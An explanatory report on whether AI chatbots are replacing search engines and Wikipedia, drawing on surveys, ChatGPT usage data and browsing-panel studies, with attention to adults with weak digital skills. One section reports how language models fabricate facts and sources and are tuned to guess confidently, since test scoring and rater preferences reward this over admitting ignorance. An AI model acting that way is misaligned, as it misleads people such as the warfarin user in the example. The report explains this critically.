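# Are AI chatbots replacing search engines and encyclopaedias, and what does this mean for people with low digital literacy?

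## Chatbots, search engines and digital literacy explained

A chatbot is a conversational program that writes an answer to a question instead of listing pages where the answer might be. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people looking something up online usually used a search engine, most often Google, or a reference site such as Wikipedia, an encyclopaedia written by volunteers. Many people now put the same questions to a chatbot, and search engines have started generating answers too. Whether chatbots are replacing the older tools, and whether people with low digital literacy gain or lose as a result, depends a good deal on how each tool arrives at an answer.

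### One question, five routes

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen. Taking both can cause serious bleeding, so a wrong answer could hurt him.

If he types the two names into a search engine, a ranking program picks pages from an index and puts them in order. He sees a list with the name of each site, such as a health service, a pharmacy chain or perhaps a forum, so he can tell where the information comes from. Most of the work is left to him, because he has to decide which pages to open and, if two disagree, which to believe. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the engine as retrieving information and the user as synthesising it.

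On Wikipedia, volunteer editors have already chosen the sources and combined them into an article. He can follow the footnotes and check the edit history to see who changed what. But the article does not directly answer his specific question, so he has to find the paragraph on interactions and work out whether it applies to him.

A chatbot that answers from training alone instead generates its reply from a very large set of numbers, which training produced from text the developer chose months earlier. It doesn't select sources or open pages for his question, so it has no page to show him. If he asks for a source, the model generates a reference the same way it generates any other sentence, and the reference may not exist. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, observe that people still mistake this process for information retrieval.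 The mistake is easy to make because the reply reads as though someone had looked the matter up.

With AI search, the system runs a search, loads the text of the pages it finds alongside the question, and has the language model write an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The software selects the pages and combines their information, and the man sees a finished answer with links. The links show which pages the system cites, but he has to open a page to find out whether it supports the sentence next to its link. The popular chatbots can work either way, so he may get an answer from the web one day and an answer from the model's training the next. The main visible difference is the links.

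Search engines can show people AI summaries they didn't ask for. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in May 2024. Its Gemini model writes a short answer from several sources, and Google usually places it at the top of the results page. People type the same query they would type into an ordinary search engine, and may not realise that a language model wrote the first thing they read. The list of links is still underneath, but they have less reason to scroll down to it.

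So the route that shows him the most about where an answer came from also takes the most effort, and the easiest route can show him nothing about it. A confident reader can choose to put in more effort to be surer of an answer. People who struggle to compare two web pages may never have got much assurance from a list of links, so it is hard to say in advance whether chatbots will leave them better or worse off. Orchard and Lodoen worry that people learn to recognise credible sources by gathering and sifting them, and that chatbots remove this practice. They base this argument on the design of the tools, not on an experiment. But they also cite an AI assistant whose simplified summaries of court opinions helped non-experts understand the rulings.

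### Why a fluent answer can be false

Language models sometimes present false statements or invented sources as fact. This is usually called hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a useful account of the cause. The researchers asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for a co-author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

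"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model is fitted to a large body of text. Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them, so a model can only learn it if the training text contains it, preferably often. The paper compares writing with a sorting task, in which a model has to separate valid statements from plausible errors in an even mixture of the two. It proves that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text was true.

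The same logic that applies to birthdays probably applies in part to drug interactions. Thousands of pages discuss taking ibuprofen with warfarin, while a rare pair of medicines might appear on only one or two. A chatbot's sentence about the rare pair will read just as smoothly, because smoothness depends on grammar and the model was trained on plenty of grammatical text.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to do well on tests will guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose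 that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 minus 3.6, or minus 3.

Developers also tune models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). This tuning can therefore reward a plausible but invented answer more than "I don't know".

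Whether better training could eliminate fabrication depends partly on what counts as fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a fabrication, which seems to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues do not count an admission of ignorance as an error, and they point out that a model which always gave one would never fabricate anything, though it would be useless. There is also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Getting models to express that uncertainty in their replies may be harder.

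Retrieving web pages helps because the model can restate a page on warfarin, for example, and has less need to reconstruct the fact from training. Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found fewer fabrications with retrieval. But a model trained under the usual scoring, which rewards guessing, may still guess when the search finds nothing clear. Retrieval also doesn't help with errors unrelated to missing facts. In ten separate trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. (Newer reasoning models count letters correctly.) The retrieved page may also be wrong, or may be about healthy adults who take no other medicine. And if the man forgets to mention his warfarin, he may get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to him.

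### Three meanings of replacement

People who say that chatbots are replacing search can mean at least three things. A person may stop using a search engine. A person may take a particular question, such as the one about ibuprofen, to a chatbot instead of a search engine but still search for everything else. Or total use of search engines may fall. Reports often conflate these claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

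People can move questions to a chatbot without running fewer searches overall. In a made-up example, a woman runs 100 searches in one month and never opens a chatbot. A year later, she takes 20 of those questions to a chatbot and searches for the other 80. But the chatbot's replies prompt 25 searches she would not otherwise have run, such as for the price of a product it named, the opening hours of a clinic or a second opinion on a dose. She now runs 105 searches a month, 5% more than before. If the replies had prompted only five extra searches, her total would have fallen by 15, which would still understate the 20 questions that moved.

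Wikipedia can also lose visits when no chatbot is involved, because someone who reads an AI summary on Google may close the page without clicking through. AI search systems also run searches themselves. Ryen White of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that human use of search engines may have peaked, while AI agents use more and more of the results. The total number of queries could therefore rise while the number typed by people falls.

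The same article ends with a forecast that answer engines (its name for AI search) will become the first choice for search, but that traditional search will not entirely disappear. Both can come true, because people could try answer engines first and still sometimes use traditional search.

### Digital literacy, AI literacy and basic literacy

Digital literacy is the set of skills needed to find, understand and evaluate information with digital tools. European policy uses a wider term, digital competence. The Joint Research Centre's *DigComp 3.0* (2025), the European Commission's reference framework, defines it as the "confident, critical and responsible use of, and engagement with, digital technologies". Digital competence covers knowledge and attitudes as well as skills, in areas from searching for information to creating content and staying safe online. The 2025 edition also integrates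 AI competence.

AI literacy is narrower than digital literacy. It means knowing what AI systems can do and where they fail, and using them critically. In *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the European Commission announced the official version of a framework in June 2026. The Commission drew it up with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs large international skills surveys. The framework lists 19 competences and is for primary and secondary schools, so it offers little to adults who left school long ago.

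The OECD defines basic literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" to achieve one's goals and take part in society.

Basic literacy, digital literacy and AI literacy overlap, but a person can have one and lack another. The man with the headache needs basic literacy to understand a sentence about bleeding risk, digital literacy to find the health service's page and tell it from an advertisement, and AI literacy to know that a chatbot's reply may not come from any web page. A retired pharmacist who avoids computers would understand the sentence easily but might never find the page. A teenager who is always on a phone might still misread the sentence after finding the page in seconds.

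### How many adults lack these skills

In 2025, 40% of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills, although 93% used the internet every week, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The share with at least basic skills rose from 56% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and was highest in the Netherlands, at 84%. The EU's target is 80% by 2030, but at the present pace it will reach only 68%, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

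The 40% comes from a survey, not a test. Eurostat asks people aged 16 to 74 what they have done online or with software recently, mostly in the previous three months, and assumes that anyone who has done an activity has the skill for it. *Measuring Digital Skills across the EU* (Vuorikari, Jerzak and colleagues, 2022) lists 30 activities in five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. To count as having basic skills, a person must have done at least one activity in every area. Reading the news online or looking up a product is enough for the information area. Checking whether something online is true also counts, but in the data used to validate the indicator, only about a quarter of respondents had done this, while roughly three quarters had read online news.

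This makes the figure an unreliable guide to who can judge an answer. Someone can pass without ever having checked a claim, or evaluate sources very well and still fail for never having changed a privacy setting or edited a file. The 40% is also a share of the whole population in that age range (Eurostat, 2024), so it includes the 6% or so who had not been online in the previous three months but excludes everyone over 74.

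The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023 by giving them tasks to solve. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average across OECD participants, 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. It puts the share at 29% for adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the method is not obvious and the situation may change. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in July 2026, counts anyone at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy and reports a figure of 31%, with results ranging from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile.

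According to the OECD's level descriptions, an adult at Level 1 can find a relevant link on a website when the task's wording points to it. The OECD gives a page of search results as an example of a text at this level. The ability to compare pieces of information by their credibility, including when sources contradict each other, appears at Level 3. About 57% of adults scored below Level 3. By this measure, most adults would have trouble with the part of the ibuprofen question that a search engine leaves to the user, even though many of them read well enough for everyday purposes.

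The 40% and 31% figures should not be added together or treated as describing the same people, because the first is based on reported habits and the second on performance, in different sets of countries. Neither survey measures how well people judge a chatbot's answer. Data are scarcer outside Europe and the OECD. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports in *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025) that only 48 countries have comparable data on skill levels. Where data exist, the ITU (2025) found that education is the strongest predictor of digital skills. Internet users with little schooling often have weak online safety skills, which leaves them more exposed to scams and hoaxes.

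## How many people use chatbots to find information

About four in ten American adults use a chatbot to look for information. In an annual survey of six countries, a similar share did so in a single week in 2026. Yet in a much larger international survey, only 1% of people called a chatbot their main source of news. All three figures can be right, because people were asked different questions. Knowing who was surveyed and exactly what they were asked helps in judging how far chatbots have replaced search.

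### American adults

The best figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said they did (Pew Research Center, 2026). The survey ran from 17 to 23 February 2026, mostly online but with some telephone interviews, and had a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

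In August 2024, 33% said yes when asked whether they had ever used a chatbot. Unlike the newer question, which is about present habits, that one also counted people who had tried ChatGPT once and given up, so the change in wording probably makes the growth look smaller than it was.

Pew then asked chatbot users what they use chatbots for. Of these users, 86% said they search for information, which is equivalent to 42% of all adults. A reader who takes the 86% as a share of all adults would wrongly think that nearly everyone does this. For news, the figures are 27% of users and 13% of adults. For medical advice, they are 42% of users and 20% of adults.

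About 24% of adults use a chatbot at least once a day, another 10% several times a week and 15% less often. Pew didn't ask how often people use one to search for information, so the 42% who ever do so include people who do it all day and people who do it a few times a year.

More people get generated answers from a search engine than from a chatbot. In the same survey, 60% said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 10% weren't sure. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 77% of adults said they come across these summaries at least sometimes. This figure can't be compared directly with the 60% from six months earlier, because people can come across a summary without reading it. On a like-for-like measure, Eddy found that the share who see summaries often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025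 to 59% in 2026, though some of that rise may be due to people noticing them more.

### Growth in six countries

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, has run a survey about generative AI every year since 2024. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. YouGov asked them what they had tried to use generative AI for in the last week, "even if it didn't work", so the results include failed attempts. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives results from the next round, which covered nine countries. Comparisons over time use only the original six.

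| Average across six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a generative AI system weekly, for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used one in the last week to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| – to research a topic | not asked | 15% | 24% |
| – to ask for advice | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| – to answer factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| – to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

This growth comes partly from more people using AI. But the share of weekly users who look for information has also risen, from about six in ten in 2024 to about three quarters in 2026.

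In the US, 35% had used AI to get information in the last week, which fits reasonably well with Pew's 42% who ever do. The figures for overall use fit less well, since the Reuters researchers found that 49% of Americans use AI weekly, the same share that Pew found ever use a chatbot. The surveys were about six months apart, and use was growing. The Reuters questionnaire also named individual products (13 in 2025), including assistants inside other apps, which may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget. The samples also differ, because YouGov's respondents sign up to take surveys. Simon and colleagues warn that such panels over-represent well-educated people and under-represent people who are not online. Pew's figure is probably the safer guide to how many Americans use chatbots, while the Reuters series is more useful for the trend.

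People who rarely or never go online are the least likely to join an online panel, so these averages are least informative about people with low digital literacy.

People who use AI for information also told the Reuters researchers that they use search engines less as a result, though browsing records are better evidence of this than people's memories.

### Who uses chatbots

Older people are much less likely to use chatbots, but those who do are about as likely as other users to look things up with them. In Pew's survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. In the two oldest groups, 37% and 20% of all adults search for information with a chatbot. That is nearly nine in ten of the chatbot users in each group, about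 the same share as among users of all ages.

The age gap nearly disappears when AI is built into a product that people already have. In the 2025 six-country survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the last week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. There was no real gap for Microsoft's Copilot or for Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp and Instagram. So people who would not look for a chatbot may still use one.

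Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults, according to Pew. Education seems to matter less than age. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that AI use was only slightly more common among people with more formal education, although people with degrees were also more likely to use it for news. Income and education are only rough indicators of digital skill.

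Pew also asked non-users why they don't use chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29%, or roughly 15% of all American adults. Most non-users (67%) said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

In the 2026 Reuters survey, people who scored higher on a true-or-false test of AI literacy had heard of more AI tools, but among people with similar awareness, higher scorers were slightly less likely to use AI or trust it, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of online research notes on the survey. The notes attribute this to knowledge of AI's limitations. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether teaching people about those limitations would change what they do.

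Use also varies a lot between countries. In 2025, weekly use of generative AI was 26% in Japan, 27% in France, 28% in the UK, 34% in Denmark, 36% in the US and 51% in Argentina. Argentina is the poorest of the six, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the differences, though Argentina's online panel may be less typical of its population than Denmark's is.

### Chatbots as a source of news

News is the only subject on which a very large survey has asked people about their main source. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America,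 and from Southern and Eastern Europe.

Most people who get news from chatbots seem to use them alongside other sources. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42% of chatbot news users do, while 35% use chatbots to get the latest news. About a third ask whether a news source is reliable, so they use the chatbot partly to check something they found elsewhere. The 24% who said chatbots are the first place they go for most things may be replacing other sources, but they make up only about 2% of everyone in the survey.

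In the 48-market survey, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The smaller Reuters survey found much higher trust. Among people who had used AI for a given purpose, 72% trusted its answers about news and 75% trusted its answers to factual questions. The surveys covered different countries, and the Reuters respondents were judging answers they had asked for themselves, not chatbot news in general. Yet trust doesn't seem to be the main reason people use AI. Asked for their reasons, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

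### What people ask ChatGPT

Survey answers depend on what people remember and what they count as "information". Seven economists, most of them at OpenAI, studied ChatGPT conversations directly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the total as 1.5 million conversations, but the breakdown by topic uses a sample of about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to mid-2025. Information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so 24% would be about 600 million. This figure is hard to compare with the number of web searches because one question can take several messages.

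For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system to protect people's privacy, so no human read the messages. According to Grounding Page, a reference site, a language model first filtered out private details, and five classifiers then sorted the messages into categories. The team tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

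The result depends heavily on how the categories are defined. "Seeking Information" is separate from "Practical Guidance", which includes tutoring and how-to advice. People used to take many of those questions to a search engine or a question-and-answer site. Tutoring and teaching alone account for about 10% of messages, according to National Review. A question about whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin could plausibly fall under either heading.

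Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, and "Doing" means getting ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email. Asking accounts for 49% of messages, according to Shaped by AI's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Information seeking is therefore about a quarter or about half of ChatGPT use, depending on the measure. The smaller figure leaves out many questions that people might once have typed into Google, while the larger one includes personal advice that they may never have looked for online.

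The data cover only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so they exclude business accounts, other chatbots and AI summaries. They also count messages rather than people, and users under 26 sent nearly half of all the messages from adults. The rise from 14% to 24% could mean that existing users began asking more factual questions, or that newcomers use ChatGPT differently from early adopters. Most importantly for the question of replacement, researchers can't tell from the conversations whether someone also searched the web for the same thing, or would have done so without ChatGPT.

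### Why estimates of replacement differ so much

In a six-country survey in summer 2025, 61% of people had used generative AI at some point, 34% used it weekly, 24% had used it for information in the last week and 6% had used it for news.

"Ever used" counts everyone who has tried a chatbot, including someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, so the figure can keep rising even while some people stop using them. "Used weekly" is a better measure of habit, but it treats one question a week the same as a hundred. "Main source" records only the source people rank first, so it can stay the same even when they move many questions from a search engine to a chatbot. The woman in the earlier example, who moved 20 of her 100 monthly questions to a chatbot, has used one and probably uses one weekly, but she would still name search as her main source.

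None of these questions measures whether people used chatbots in place of something else. Polls that ask about replacement, including those that marketing firms commission, can produce very high figures even when everyone is truthful. If a firm asks an online panel, "Have you ever used AI instead of a search engine?", a person who once asked ChatGPT for a soup recipe can say yes. If the firm asks only AI users, it also excludes about half of adults, which raises the percentage, just as Pew's 42% becomes 86%. A firm that sells advice on how to appear in chatbot answers also has an obvious reason to publicise the larger number.

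Small or unusual samples can also produce results that favour search engines. Lund, Warren and Teel (2026), in *Measuring university students' satisfaction with traditional search engines and generative AI tools*, surveyed 236 students at American universities. On average, the students rated their satisfaction with search engines at 3.12 out of 4 and with AI at 2.11. About three quarters were graduate students, and a similar share studied natural or computing sciences. The researchers surveyed whoever they could reach, so the scores can't be generalised to all students, let alone to adults with weak digital skills.

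In an Italian survey, 34% of chatbot users said they had partly replaced web search with chatbots, and 5% said they had completely replaced it. Even when a question asks directly about replacement, separating partial from complete replacement leaves room for spin. One headline could say that 39% of users have replaced search, and another that 95% still use it.

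## Whether people who use chatbots search the web less

Surveys about replacement rely on people's own sense of how their habits have changed, but researchers can count searches directly using browsing records, which log the web addresses that members of a research panel visit. In the United States, people who take up a chatbot on a computer seem to search more for a few weeks, then less after about five months. One study found a later fall of just over 20% and another found a fall of about 39%, so most searching continues. A third study found a rise in searching but followed people for only 12 weeks.

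### How browsing records can test replacement

All three studies use data from Comscore, an audience-measurement company whose software logs the web addresses that a household's computer requests. The log records Google searches and visits to ChatGPT, but not what the person asked the chatbot.

The researchers compare households that have adopted a chatbot with households that will adopt one later. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would be misleading, because the two groups may have searched different amounts all along. Looking only at the same people before and after they start using a chatbot would not account for how searching varies with the time of year.

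Suppose one household starts using ChatGPT in March and another in October. Between February and August, the first goes from 40 searches a week to 28, and the second from 30 to 25. The second household was not yet using ChatGPT, so its fall of five is an estimate of how much the first household's searches would have fallen without it. The first household's searches fell by 12, so the researchers attribute the other seven to ChatGPT. They repeat this comparison for every week in which households started using ChatGPT and average the results. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

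The estimate is only right if the two households' searches would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. They might not have, because people choose when to adopt. A student who starts a dissertation in March may take up ChatGPT and double her searches in the same week. When she hands the dissertation in, her searches drop, and in the data it looks as though ChatGPT replaced them. Researchers can check whether early and late adopters' searches changed at a similar rate before adoption, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so without the chatbot.

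The definition of adoption can also distort the results for the first few weeks. All three teams date adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks of chatbot use, which excludes people who try ChatGPT once and give up. But people who use a chatbot three weeks in a row are probably spending a lot of time at the computer, so they are likely to search more too. Two of the teams adjust for this using visits to email sites, and one of those also uses visits to shopping and news sites.

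### A fall after five months

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 Americans who adopted a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. Before adopting, they averaged about 33 searches a week. In the first three weeks of use they ran about 18 more than expected from the comparison group's trend, and from then until week 19 there was no detectable difference. From week 20 they ran about seven fewer a week, a fall of 21.7%.

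The size of that fall is quite uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from almost no fall to one of about 43%. When the team assigned adoption weeks to people at random, the effect disappeared, which makes a statistical accident less likely. Padilla and colleagues also argue that any rival explanation would have to begin when people adopt a chatbot, yet have no effect for five months. The student's dissertation might fit this pattern, but such projects would have to be common among adopters to produce the whole effect. The team's own explanation is that people gradually learn which questions a chatbot can handle.

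Searches containing a question word, such as "how" or "why", fell by about a third. Long queries fell slightly more, and queries of one or two words slightly less. The estimate for searches for only the name of a website, such as "reddit", was also a fall of about 30%, but people ran fewer than one of these a week, so the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. People use these searches to get to a site, and the chatbots of 2023 were little help with that because they mostly gave no links. The study gives good evidence that searches for information fell, but much less evidence that searches for a particular website held up.

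Nearly all the chatbots in this study answered only from their training data. They could not look up the day's news or a shop's opening hours, so people still had plenty of reasons to search the web.

### More searching and more websites

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, concluded that chatbots complement search engines. They studied 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searching jumped at adoption and then declined, but the estimates for weeks 8 to 12 were too noisy for the team to draw a firm conclusion. The number of different websites people visited each week also jumped and stayed above its earlier level for all 12 weeks, although the gap narrowed.

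The same people also searched more in weeks when they used a chatbot more. In a week with one chatbot visit, they made about 6.6 more search visits and visited about 2.4 more websites than in a week with none. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean the chatbot caused the extra searches. Someone planning a holiday, for example, has more questions for both tools.

Their regression method can also give wrong results when an effect builds up over time, because it may use households that have already adopted chatbots as a comparison group. Padilla and colleagues chose a different method for this reason, though they got similar results with the older one.

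Gholami and colleagues also used a browser extension to record full pages, including chatbot conversations, from 308 Chrome users. They counted a new browsing session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Among chatbot users, only about 8% of sessions included a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. People visited about 21 websites in sessions with both tools, 17 in search-only sessions and six in chatbot-only sessions. After the team adjusted for session length and compared each person with themselves, sessions with both tools had only about two more websites than search-only sessions. The team recruited participants mainly through Facebook advertisements, so the figures may not hold for Americans in general.

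A chatbot can replace some of a person's web searches even if they use both a chatbot and a search engine in the same session. For example, someone who used to plan a trip with six searches may now run three and ask ChatGPT their other questions.

### ChatGPT with web search

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, for free users with an account on 16 December, and for people without an account on 5 February 2025. In *Answering Without Referring*, Shi, Zhu and Gu (2026) followed a panel of 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. The paper's 12 November 2026 version reports separate tests for households that were new to ChatGPT and households that already used it.

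The panel included 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT and had enough data to study. Before that, they ran about 35 searches a week. They ran about nine more a week in the first four weeks after starting, about six fewer in weeks 4 to 19, and about 14 fewer in weeks 20 to 30. The last change is a fall of about 39%, though the data are compatible with falls from roughly 13% to 65%. This estimate comes mostly from households that started before February 2025, because the records end in July. Shi and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the fall, since the households chose when to start.

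Households that adopted ChatGPT on or after 5 February cut back on web searches sooner. In weeks 4 to 19 they ran about 15 fewer searches a week, while earlier adopters showed almost no change in those weeks. Web search may have made ChatGPT a better substitute from the start. But the later group shrank from 597 households at adoption to 54 by week 19 because the records ran out. When the analysis included only households observed throughout, the gap between the groups over the first 20 weeks narrowed from about 13 searches a week to 7.5 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

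For existing users, the team relied on 5 February, a date chosen by OpenAI rather than by the households. They compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households' searches did not change detectably relative to the Gemini households'. The estimated difference was zero, give or take about four searches a week.

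Shi and colleagues split the households at 18.5 searches a week, the median for the ChatGPT group. Those that had searched less than this cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or about 36%, though another estimation method gave a fall of 2.8 a week. Those that had searched more showed no detectable change. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the team chose the split after trying alternatives and calls the analysis exploratory.

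Light searchers' recorded use of ChatGPT rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, or about one extra session every nine weeks. If that were all the extra use, each new session would have replaced more than 30 searches, which seems oddly high. The logs probably miss most conversations by people without an account, since Shi and colleagues note that the request they use to detect conversations hardly appears for such users. That gap may well explain the odd figure, but it also means that the data can't show directly that ChatGPT replaced the missing searches.

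The main result in their July version was that searches fell by 9.4% on average and by 17.0% after 20 weeks. That version pooled all three dates and compared the households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Outlets including PPC Land, a marketing news site, covered the 9.4% figure, which still circulates. The November version replaces that analysis with the Gemini comparison and no longer shows an average fall. Gemini users are probably the fairer comparison, because they had also chosen to use a chatbot.

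### How the three studies fit together

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people adopted | Dec 2022 to Dec 2023 | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | Oct 2024 to July 2025 |
| New adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| Weekly searches, first 3–4 weeks | up by 18 | up | up by 9 |
| Weekly searches, until week 19 | no detectable change | declining, imprecise (ends at week 12) | down by 6 |
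| Weekly searches, from week 20 | down by 7 (22%) | not followed | down by 14 (39%) |

The studies disagree mostly because they tracked people's searching for different lengths of time. Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12 and found no fall. Padilla and colleagues had found mainly a burst of extra searching by that point, but they continued for longer and found a fall later.

The findings about websites can also be reconciled, because the studies measured different things at different stages. Padilla and colleagues found that page requests to sites outside the 500 most visited fell by about 26% from week 20, while Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more different sites in the first 12 weeks. People could visit more sites at first and later load fewer pages from the smaller ones.

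The zero effect for existing ChatGPT users doesn't contradict the 39% either. Both groups in that test already had a chatbot, so it measures the effect of adding web search to ChatGPT and excludes any searches people had already given up. If the Gemini households were also moving questions from Google to their chatbot at the time, the comparison would cancel out that shift too.

The results also depend on which households the researchers look at, though the reason is less certain. Shi and colleagues suggest that light and heavy searchers want different things from a search engine. Before February 2025, light searchers' clicks went to online tools more often, and to social media less often, than heavy searchers' clicks did. ChatGPT can solve an equation that someone would otherwise take to a maths website, but it can't replace a particular YouTube video. The direct evidence for this explanation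 is weak. Their main method estimates that search clicks to online tools fell by 46% after the change, but their alternative method estimates a fall of 10%, and the true figure could be zero.

So chatbots can add to searching at first and replace some of it later. The woman in the earlier example moved 20 questions to a chatbot, whose replies prompted 25 new searches. She might therefore search more than before in her first weeks, but less by the sixth month. Even after a 39% fall, the adopters in the most recent study would still be running more than 20 searches a week, so chatbots replaced only part of their searching.

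### Fewer clicks through to websites

A person who moves a question from Google to ChatGPT is also less likely to visit an outside website. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded click to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it, while about one in ten of those that used Google never clicked through from Google.

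A session here means one conversation, which ends when the person leaves it for more than an hour. It can contain several questions, so people have more chances to click during a ChatGPT session than after a single Google query. In July 2025, the one month when the team could reliably count individual messages, people clicked after only 1.3% of messages.

Part of the gap must come from what people use each tool for, since someone who asks ChatGPT to write an email doesn't need to visit a website afterwards. The gap was still 29 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between households and weeks. It also barely changed when they compared sessions surrounded by similar browsing, though the surrounding browsing is only a rough guide to what someone was trying to do. When a session has no click, the person may have got a good answer, given up, or reached a site in a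 way that the browser didn't record as coming from ChatGPT.

Gholami and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result, but they counted website visits more broadly. In their browser-extension data, people visited an outside website within five minutes of about 70% of chatbot queries, compared with 64% of search queries. These visits included sites that people reached through Google or had open in another tab. Shi and colleagues counted only visits that the browser recorded as coming from ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues also found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions had search-engine activity within half an hour before or after. People who use ChatGPT are usually browsing the web around the same time, but they rarely reach a website through the chatbot.

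### Total searches and OpenAI's comparison with Google

A large fall in searches among chatbot adopters can be hard to see in total search volume. If one searcher in ten cut back by 39% and everyone else searched as much as before, the total would fall by only about 4%. In the Comscore data, ChatGPT reached 4.6% of active households in October 2024 and nearly 8% by mid-2025, while the share using Google stayed near 49%. Searches per household fell between March and July 2025 in the panel that Shi and colleagues followed, but they don't attribute this to ChatGPT, and people may search less as summer approaches.

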